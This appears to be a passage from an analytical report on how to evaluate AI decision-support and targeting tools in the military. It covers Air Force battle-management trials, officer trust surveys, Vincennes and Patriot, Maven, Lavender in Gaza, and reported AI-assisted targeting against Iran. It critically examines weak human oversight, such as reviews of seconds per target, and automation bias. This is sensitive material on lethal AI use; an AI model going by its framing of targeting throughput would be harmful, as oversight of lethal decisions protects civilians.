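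The last figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude said that the crew had produced three plans and the software ten, so comparing time per plan instead of total time makes the software's apparent speed advantage more than three times larger. Ohlund's lower figure may come from different problems or include some human work. None of the three figures measures how long a crew needs to check a plan and settle on it.

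Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, also described the plans less favorably than the press release did, telling reporters in September 2025 that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of software that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. The aircraft, weapon and target in such a plan are all real, so a battle manager would have to know how the weapon's seeker works to see the mistake.

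His account is consistent with the claim that the software was as accurate as people, because the crews may have made just as many mistakes, but the Air Force released no error rate for them. It did report that one company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Officials said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, but the crews did not use that version. A change designed after seeing the errors on 20 problems may also help less on new ones.

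Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time for checks and balances. Both explanations are plausible, and both mean that the trial tested early prototypes, so its results are weak evidence of how good a finished product would be.

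### 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. The software now had to produce courses of action that combined several steps and supporting forces. The problems included planning an airstrike, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy vessel that had lost power. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

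Neither Henley's release nor Ohlund's later interview in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* identifies the judges or says whether they knew which plans came from software. That knowledge could easily have affected the scores, because "viable" is a matter of judgement and people who have spent two weeks helping to build a tool may judge its plans leniently. Evaluators can reduce this problem by copying every plan onto the same form, removing anything that identifies its author, and giving the forms to planners from outside the project. At least two planners should judge each plan, because experts disagree, as they did when grading the briefs in MA-Bench.

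The two accounts also omit the number of crews, problems and plans, so an outsider can't calculate the uncertainty. If 29 of the best system's 30 plans were viable, it would score 97 per cent, but its true rate could be as low as 83 per cent. If 2,900 of 3,000 were viable, the range of plausible rates would look far narrower, but 3,000 variations on plans for the same few problems would not be independent.

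Comparing the best machine with typical people overstates the machine's advantage. Seven software teams took part. If their seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent through luck alone. If five crews scored 30, 40, 48, 55 and 67 per cent, the figure comparable to the best machine's score would be the best crew's 67 per cent, not the average of 48.

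The Air Force could reasonably answer that it would buy the best tool, not the average one, and luck of this size cannot explain a gap of 49 points. It should still test the winning tool on new problems before relying on the 97 per cent. The scores of the other six tools would also help show whether the result reflects AI planning in general or one company's work.

Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The operators had received the same briefing pack, about 20 pages long, and had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified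 substitutes for the figures operators normally use.

The 48 per cent figure therefore reflects a mixed group doing unfamiliar work. It may be realistic, since crews in a real crisis would also meet problems outside their training. The trial gives some evidence that software can help people in that position, but it doesn't show that the software plans better than specialists in their own field. Comparing it with a crew that included an electronic-warfare officer and a naval planner would have been a harder and more informative test.

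The trial left the effect of clouds, the problem in Claude's example from the previous sprint, largely untested. Because of limits in the simulation, staff introduced weather by hand, announcing airfield closures or delays. A tool could score 97 per cent under these conditions and still propose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus of the trial, whereas SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls it a key one.

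The share of viable plans also exaggerates the difference a commander would notice, because she needs only one good plan. If a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, at least one will be viable about 86 per cent of the time. That figure is too high, because a crew that misreads the problem will probably spoil all three. The commander also has to recognise the good plan. An evaluator should therefore judge the plan the crew finally chose, which the published results leave out.

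Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. For the same reason, the trial cannot support this claim, though it may be true. The trial produced scores for a machine (97 per cent) and for people (48 per cent), but the Air Force would also need a score for the team to test her claim.

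### Checking plans outside one's own field

The trials also revealed a tension between helping crews and keeping them able to object to the software's suggestions. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor on something, he thinks at once of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He valued software that could suggest a satellite, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. That lack of training would presumably also make it hard for him to notice if the software suggested the wrong satellite.

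Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle-network programmes, recommends keeping uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators have a good sense of what the results should look like and can second-guess them (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). That would make oversight easier, but it would also limit the software to problems where crews need it least.

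Ohlund expects the human role to shrink in some tasks. He told SIGNAL Media that a person "in the loop" helps to create the decision, whereas a person "on the loop" makes some final decisions while the computer recommends, prioritises and sequences everything. Before the Air Force moves a task from the first arrangement to the second, it needs to know how often crews catch non-viable plans, but the public accounts of the three sprints don't give the number that crews received or rejected.

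Some operators gave favourable opinions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the third sprint as a sceptic but came to trust the software, describing some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. Her description suggests that the tool fitted her work, although she had also spent the sprint alongside its developers. Crews who are ordered to adopt a finished tool may be less willing to use it. The War Zone mentions an older test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

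### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three functions in a trial called MASH, a name whose first word is now "Multi". One tool identified what the crew could do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third built courses of action around the match. Different companies supplied the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force members joined the crews.

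When tools are connected, an error in one can cause errors in the next. If each of the three companies' tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and each needs a correct input from the one before, the chain is right about 73 per cent of the time. The crew might improve on that by catching an early mistake if it sees the intermediate results. If it sees only the finished plan, it has to work out which tool went wrong.

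Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that his team completed five or six taskings with the tool, when a week earlier it had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one. This is closer to a measure of the whole team than the software's speed is, and the gain is much smaller than 400 times. But it is one captain's estimate, and his team had a week of practice between the two results.

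The operators at MASH also acted as expert evaluators, with the developers seated directly behind them. This arrangement is excellent for improving software, and Henley reports a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. It is poorly suited to a final verdict, however, because the operators had shaped the software they were judging and sat close to its developers. An independent evaluation would use a frozen version of the software with new crews and new problems.

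DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported in July that, according to Ohlund, analysis of the trial was still under way and initial trends were similar to the earlier successes. He described faster decisions and more viable options but gave no figures for either.

The next DASH sprint, also in July, paid more attention to workload. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists from the research laboratory and its human-performance wing analysing operators' workload data. Frost, who led the laboratory's part, concluded in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that battle management poses the same mental challenges in air and space operations, and that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources.

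Both conclusions are reasonable guesses, but the release describes a single integrated crew and gives no workload scores. One crew cannot establish that the work is equally hard in every domain. Operators can also free up resources by neglecting to check recommendations, as did the officer who approved launcher alerts on the score alone. To tell whether the tools eased the work or led the crew to check less, a reader would need the workload scores with and without the tools, and the number of bad recommendations the crew rejected under each condition.

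An officer's account published by the Modern War Institute takes a different view of planning software. His headquarters used AI during a rotation and found that it made the staff's work more rigorous. But the plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer instead of asking the AI for them, because that stage depends on imagination, knowledge of the terrain and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. The author considers this the most important finding of the rotation.

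The judgement came from people who chose not to use the tool for that purpose, so it isn't evidence that the tool would have done badly. The tasks also differ. A DASH course of action mostly matches aircraft, sensors and weapons to a known target, and software can check fuel, range and timing against a table. The headquarters had to decide where to concentrate its forces and what to hold in reserve, and those answers can't be looked up in a table. Success at DASH would therefore be weak evidence for giving software the headquarters' task.

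### Faster and better decisions

A faster decision is sometimes better. A perfect plan that takes 19 minutes is useless against a launcher that will drive away in 15. If the launcher has broken down and will still be there tomorrow, the time that software saves helps only if the crew uses it to check the plan or do other work.

An evaluator can combine speed and quality by setting a realistic deadline for each problem and recording what the crew had done when it passed. Here are invented results for 20 problems:

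| How the crew worked | Sound plan in time | Unsound plan in time | No plan in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Took the software's first plan | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Checked the software's plans before choosing | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The crew that takes the first plan is the fastest. It finds five more sound plans than the crew without software, but it acts on twice as many unsound ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unsound plan would do. The crew that checks first is slower and misses two deadlines, but it does better than the crew without software on every count.

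The Air Force may already have much of the data for such a table. At the July 2026 sprint, software from its research laboratory displayed measurements of the decision process for each run, both in the unaided baseline and with the companies' tools. The Air Force would also need independent assessments of the plans the crews chose.

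## Surveys, interviews and field studies of military users

Researchers survey military users about which systems they would accept, interview them about their work and watch them do it. They use these methods to study questions such as whether a captain would reject a tool's advice in front of a colonel who wants it used, or who does the analysts' old work a year after the tool arrives. Crew trials seldom answer such questions, since they show what operators do with a tool over a few days, often with its developers in the room. Surveys, interviews and field studies can explain why people don't use a reliable tool or don't challenge an unreliable one, but they can't establish whether a tool's outputs are right.

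### What officers would accept

A conjoint experiment makes respondents weigh one feature against others, so it can show what officers would give up for human oversight. Asking them directly whether oversight matters wouldn't show this, because nearly all of them would probably say yes. In the usual form, each respondent chooses between two imaginary systems shown side by side, then repeats the task with new pairs. A computer sets every feature at random.

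Suppose respondents choose a system 60 per cent of the time when it needs an officer's approval and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The other features vary at random, so they are about the same on average for systems with and without the approval rule, and the rule accounts for the 20-point difference. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect. Because it is an average, it could be the same whether most respondents care a little about approval or a few care about nothing else.

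Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 with officers attending that college and the Naval War College. The services draw their generals and admirals from such officers. *Trust but Verify*, which Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses.

In the study Lushenko (2026) describes in *AI, trust, and the war room*, each officer rated nine systems one at a time, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), rather than choosing between pairs. This produced more than 800 ratings. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Nine features varied: platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Lushenko then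 converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Points on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
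| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The platform made no clear difference, and neither did the news that China or Russia had adopted the technology.

Civilian casualties had the largest effect, but the size of each effect depends on how much the feature varied. One officer's comment refers to systems that cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties. A change from almost none to that many is far bigger than a change from moderate to maximum precision, so the table doesn't show that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision.

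The smaller effects are also less certain. Lushenko counts a result as statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time. His design allows more than 20 comparisons, so about two would pass that test by chance even if no feature mattered. The effects of casualties, precision and autonomy were significant at the 0.1 per cent level. He also showed officers one scenario twice, and their two answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

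The ratings do not fully support some of his conclusions. He stresses international regulation, but systems under international rules averaged 0.67 and those under American rules 0.66, a difference that could easily be chance. The officers preferred regulated systems, whoever regulated them. He also describes the officers as sceptical of AI, but "mild trust" would be a fairer description, since nearly all the averages he reports lie above the scale's midpoint of 0.5. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, and only the highest level of civilian casualties pulled the average below the midpoint, to 0.47.

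The result on autonomy is more useful to designers. Officers rated shared control highest, at 0.68, and rated both full autonomy and manual operation lower, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible.

Their answers are harder to turn into a pass mark. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that leave no human accountable. The launcher tool in the earlier example finds 95 per cent of launchers, but only 49 per cent of its alerts are right. The officer might accept or reject such a tool depending on which figure the supplier quoted. A better question would describe the consequence, for example by telling users that about half of their alerts will be lorries and asking whether they would use the tool.

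The 2026 article and *Trust but Verify* apparently report the same survey, since the month, the colleges and several of the officers' comments are identical. The 2026 article presents these ratings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis that might escalate, while *Trust but Verify* presents the survey as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield. A conference abstract from June 2025, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room*, also describes the survey. An evaluator should therefore count the three publications as one finding.

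The scenario does not mention a strategic decision. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, because senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy, and he invites skeptics to repeat the survey with an explicitly strategic scenario. The ratings concern an unspecified Army technology, so applying them to planning software is an extrapolation.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

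Officers can want the army to adopt a system they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reports a separate experiment at the same two colleges. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI that worked on tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. The baseline group read a scenario that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it.

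When machines oversaw strategic decisions, officers' trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group and their support was 18.3 per cent lower. When humans oversaw strategic decisions, the arrangement closest to decision support, trust was 10.5 per cent lower. When machines oversaw tactical decisions, however, support was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the baseline group, and officers supported the arrangement more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls machine oversight of tactical decisions "minotaur warfare", because the machine is the head and soldiers are the body.

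In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke say that senior officers learn from military culture to support AI capabilities they don't trust, because military leaders describe AI as a game-changing technology. If they are right, the people with enough rank to stop a bad tool may be keeping their doubts to themselves.

But the experiment didn't vary what the officers' superiors wanted, so it can't test this explanation. An officer might also support a system before she trusts it for good reasons, such as wanting the army to buy a few and test them, or thinking that an imperfect tool is better than none. A researcher could separate these motives by telling half the respondents that their commander has praised a tool, then asking all of them whether they would report a fault in it. If fewer of those told about the praise said yes, the commander's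 opinion would be suppressing objections.

The two experiments also appear to disagree about foreign competition. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI obliges the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that a rival had a technology made no difference. Both results can be true because officers already held the belief before the experiment, and it may go with a general enthusiasm for technology.

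Support can also be lower than approval. Lushenko offered a survey about drones to every chaplain in the US Army and found that they could regard a use of drones as legitimate and still support it less.

### Rank and generation

In November 2023, Lushenko extended his survey to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The Modern War Institute reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

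The difference could weaken human oversight. A colonel might approve a tool because she expects a lieutenant to reject doubtful targets, while the lieutenant would tolerate more mistakes than she would. Neither would learn this from the written procedure.

Age may not be the cause. Cadets and colonels also differ in rank, education and combat experience, and in the 2023 experiment officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko's 2026 article cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI, which doesn't fit the simple view that younger people trust AI more.

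*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko said one of their findings was that training can bring cadets to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. He added that cadets may be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives.

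The philosopher Adam Henschke pointed out in the same discussion that higher trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Sparrow warned against deferring to people who grew up with a technology, who may understand it better but may also have stopped noticing its flaws. Henschke thinks armies could teach soldiers when to question an AI's commands, much as they have taught the law of war. An evaluator could test such a course by checking whether its graduates reject more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice.

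### Interviews with pilots

Survey respondents can answer only the questions the researcher thought of. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but also follows up on whatever the person raises. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports 14 such interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates.

The pilots saw themselves as parents of a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, unethical behaviour would probably lower their trust. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had processed the situation, and they worried that they might not be able to.

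A five-point trust scale would have missed this attitude, which suggests that users may excuse a tool's errors for as long as they regard it as a prototype. That could be a long time if developers update the software every few weeks. Captain Mohan's readiness to blame the Air Force's data for the tools' errors is consistent with this attitude. Fourteen interviews can show that the attitude exists but not how common it is, and the pilots were mostly describing how they would react to hypothetical situations.

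Published interview studies of intelligence analysts and targeting staffs are scarce. An analyst can't easily explain why she took a name off a target list without revealing secrets, a problem pilots don't face when they discuss an imagined teammate. Outsiders therefore rely heavily on journalists and on insiders such as the officer who described his headquarters' use of planning software. GAO's survey of officials on ten AI projects comes close to such a study for the development side, but it covered requirements and monitoring rather than how an engineer chooses an alert threshold or who can overrule her.

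### How practice sets the standard of control

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, doubts that requiring a person in the decision loop achieves much. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person who merely approves the result may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision.

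Her alternative begins with human agency, the capacity to decide and act. When an officer works with software, she argues, this capacity depends on how the two interact and on the people who labelled the training data and designed the system, so neither the officer nor the software holds it alone. She calls this distributed agency. Under the same formal rule, an officer can have plenty of room for judgement or very little, depending on how the officer and the software work together.

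Bode also criticises the habit of giving machines the tasks they do better and people the rest, on the assumption that each side's strengths stay fixed. But if software takes over searching and an officer is left to watch for rare errors, she has a job that people have long been known to do badly.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) comes from a research project, led by Bode, that treats norms as standards of appropriate behaviour which emerge and change through practice. An invented case shows how this could happen with the launcher tool. A headquarters orders its officer to examine the evidence behind every alert. At two minutes each, the day's alerts take her six and a half hours. During an enemy attack she has less time and cuts each check to 20 seconds, and no mistake comes to light. At that pace the day's alerts take 65 minutes, so her commander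 gives her other duties. Her replacement learns the job from her. A few months later, 20 seconds is the accepted standard of control and an officer who takes two minutes holds everyone up, although the written order hasn't changed.

An evaluator would find nothing wrong by reading the order. She would have to track how long the officers' checks took over several months and count how many known errors they caught. The error count matters because checks can get faster without control getting weaker. The officer may have learned to recognise a launcher quickly.

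The account is plausible but is based on little direct observation. Bode's brief is mainly conceptual. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed published material on Maven and on systems used in the Ukraine and Gaza wars, and added their observations from events, including United Nations talks in Geneva and conferences in Vienna, The Hague and Seoul. Researchers can learn at such events how officials talk about control, but they can't observe how a tired officer checks a target at night.

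Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that, without privileged access, they could seldom tell exactly which technologies a system contained or what part it played in a particular decision to use force. They present their findings as signs of trends. They also do not assume that a "decision support" system supports its users, since it may reduce the human role instead.

### Stated trust and actual behaviour

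Researchers inside the armed forces can reach soldiers more easily, but their position affects who answers. Lushenko surveyed officers at his own college and one other, and neither of his accounts of the conjoint survey gives a response rate. A low rate can leave the views of the whole invited group very uncertain. If a researcher invites 400 officers, 100 reply and 60 of those trust a tool, the true figure for all 400 could be anywhere from 15 to 90 per cent. Random assignment makes the comparison between systems fair among the people who replied, but it can't show what the others think. Lushenko calls his respondents a convenience sample and says they don't represent the US military.

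A single institution can also be unrepresentative. West Point cadets did well in the aircraft-identification experiment, but Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was probably not typical of the wider military. The outlet reported that the academy had made humans and machines its special academic theme for 2024–25.

Even a representative survey would record opinions instead of behaviour. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but his respondents only gave ratings, which had no consequences for them. He acknowledges that they did so without the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. They also knew the number of casualties in advance, which no commander does. As the civilian experiments showed, questionnaire scores poorly predict how often people follow advice. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) also cautions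 that surveys written for human teams or ordinary automation may not capture what happens in a team that includes autonomous agents.

In 2019, researchers at the Australian Defence Force Academy surveyed officer cadets, and Galliott and Wyatt used the answers to study how perceived risks and benefits affected the cadets' willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons. Many of those cadets should now be serving officers. A long follow-up to such a survey would help, because researchers could compare what respondents said with what they later did, provided the survey kept a confidential link to each respondent.

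Interviewees may repeat the official position, especially if they think a superior will read the transcript. A researcher can reduce this problem by interviewing each rank separately and asking about particular events. If asked "Do you feel free to reject an alert?", people may simply answer yes. It is harder to repeat the official position in response to "When did you last reject an alert, and whom did you have to tell?", and the researcher can compare that answer with the software's log.

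### Workarounds, pressure and lost skills

Despite these weaknesses, interviews and observation are likely to reveal things that performance tests miss. Testers usually supply the logins, train the operators and suspend the ordinary chain of command, which removes many of the conditions that shape a tool's use. The software's own records are also easy to misread, as some invented examples show:

| What the software records | What an observer could find |
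|---|---|
| One officer clears every alert on the night shift | Three people share her login |
| Nobody rejected an alert this week | A rejection requires a written explanation to the colonel, but an approval doesn't |
| Forty alerts remain open | The unit keeps a paper list of farms where the tool mistakes irrigation pipes for launchers |
| Analysts open only the images that have boxes | New analysts never learned to search an image without one |

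The paper list is a good workaround, but it stops being useful if the developer's updates change where the detector makes mistakes. The colonel's rule pressures officers to approve alerts, although nobody has ordered them to. The last row may indicate a loss of skill that the unit would discover only when the tool failed.

Once an observer has found such a problem, an evaluator can measure it. She might measure lost skill by asking analysts to search images without the tool at the start and end of a year. If analysts who use the tool in their daily work fall from finding 85 per cent of launchers to 70, while similar analysts who work without it fall from 85 to 82, the tool probably accounts for about 12 points of the decline. She could measure the colonel's influence by adding known errors to the alerts and comparing how many of those errors officers reject before and after he drops the rule.

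People may check the tool's output more carefully while a researcher is watching. Long visits reduce this effect, and the software's logs can show whether users spend less time checking after she leaves. A problem at one headquarters may reflect its commander more than the tool, so she should visit units that differ in leadership and workload. She can film soldiers using the system in an exercise, then rebuild the same terrain and controls in a simulator and change one condition at a time.

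When a researcher studies a classified headquarters, the armed force decides whom she meets and may remove the unit's name, the tool's error rates or whole incidents before she publishes. She can still report how many people she interviewed, their ranks, who selected them and what kinds of material the reviewers removed. If the commander chose all twelve interviewees and none described pressure to approve, that is weak evidence that there was no such pressure.

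## Evidence from systems used in war

When a system contributes to a disaster in war, investigators can question the crew and study recordings of what the system displayed. They can often work out how the failure happened, but seldom how common such failures are. Investigators published detailed findings on two older cases, both involving conventional software rather than learned models.

### Vincennes and Patriot

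On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output. They cite the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

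The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code but had not labeled the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had to interpret the data. Some reported that the aircraft was descending. One reported a military code, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

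The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude beside each aircraft's symbol, so he depended on what his crew read from smaller displays and called out. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens. The case is therefore partly about operator fit. Training crews to trust Aegis would have done little to help a captain who never saw the correct altitude.

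The Patriot air-defence system uses software to classify flying objects from their radar tracks. On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, the software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and a Patriot battery shot the jet down, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The Patriot software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

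The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion about Patriot as a whole. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, so its operation was largely automatic. In Iraq it faced few missiles but many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties past about 60 batteries. The board estimated that this gave Patriot millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

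In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was descending, although their Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified as missiles. An army that studied only the Vincennes case might train its crews to trust their software more, and studying only the Patriot cases might lead it to do the opposite, but neither approach would help a crew that can't tell when the software is right.

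### The 18th Airborne Corps

The best-known figure for Maven's benefits, mentioned earlier, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. The study reports that roughly 20 people in the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

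Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended a development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the research and shared data from the system. But the study does not define "performance" and gives no timings, error rates or source for the comparison. It describes how the corps and its suppliers built Maven, and Probasco considered it inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. Kahn and colleagues, citing her work, add that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but the study does not include that figure.

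The two head counts may also cover different groups. The 20 people worked in the cell, while the 2,000 apparently included staff who supported the Iraq cell from outside. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If the 20 people depended on another 150 analysts and engineers elsewhere, the reduction in staff would still be large, but about twelvefold instead of a hundredfold.

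The corps fired at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell faced an enemy who hid and moved. The corps also benefited from two decades of other improvements. Maven gave it direct access to satellite images and replaced a manual chain of requests and approvals with a digital one. Those changes would have saved time even without a learned model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

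Probasco's most useful evidence about reliance is that soldiers noticed when accuracy fell as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off. This looks like appropriate reliance, at least for faults that the soldiers could see. The corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. A grade is not a measurement either, but it suggests that the unit with the most experience of Maven was less satisfied than the staffing figures imply.

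### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel, an Israeli system, recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender, the database described earlier, scores people. Most of the public evidence about Lavender comes from journalists' anonymous sources, whose account the Israeli military disputes.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Abraham's sources also described a check of several hundred names, in which staff judged Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time.

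The error rate of about 10 percent that staff found in a sample of Lavender's list is a rare example of an error rate from a war. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. But staff were comparing Lavender with their own intelligence, which could also be wrong. The sample also can't show how many militants Lavender missed, because it included only names on the list.

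The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to check that it meets the legal requirements. They did not say in the denial how long these examinations took in practice, how often analysts rejected a name, or how many of the people analysts approved as targets were militants.

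Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post*, write that early reports of reviews taking seconds were likely incorrect. In their account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and treat the wider controversy as outside their subject, so it casts doubt on the early reports but does not refute them. Practice may also have differed between units or changed during the war.

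The reform needed depends on which account of the 20-second reviews is right. If reviewers were rushing, giving them more time or fewer names might have helped. If commanders had accepted a lower standard of evidence, a careful reviewer could spend an hour on a name and still approve it correctly under the rules. An outside evaluator would need to know both the review times and the required level of confidence, and Israel has published neither.

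Even less is publicly known about Gospel's accuracy. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its targeting staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. His figures measure output, so they don't show how accurate the system was.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used Maven on a much larger scale. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data they cite, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified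 the most important targets and helped to choose weapons for them.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives a slightly different account of the first day. It reports that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. An evaluator would need to know which account is right, because some of the targets may have come from older lists that people had prepared without Maven.

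A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each. The table gives the same calculation for the campaign's average pace and for 5,000 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry report that Katrina Manson's book on Maven gives the latter as the rate the programme can now reach.

| Targets in 24 hours | One team | Ten teams |
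|---|---|---|
| 342 (average of 13,000 strikes over 38 days) | 4 min 13 s | 42 min |
| 1,000 | 1 min 26 s | 14 min 24 s |
| 5,000 | 17 s | 2 min 53 s |

The first row counts each strike as a separate target, although commanders often strike a large target several times. More importantly, none of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a target. Central Command has not said how many teams it had, and staff may have examined many of the first day's targets months before the war.

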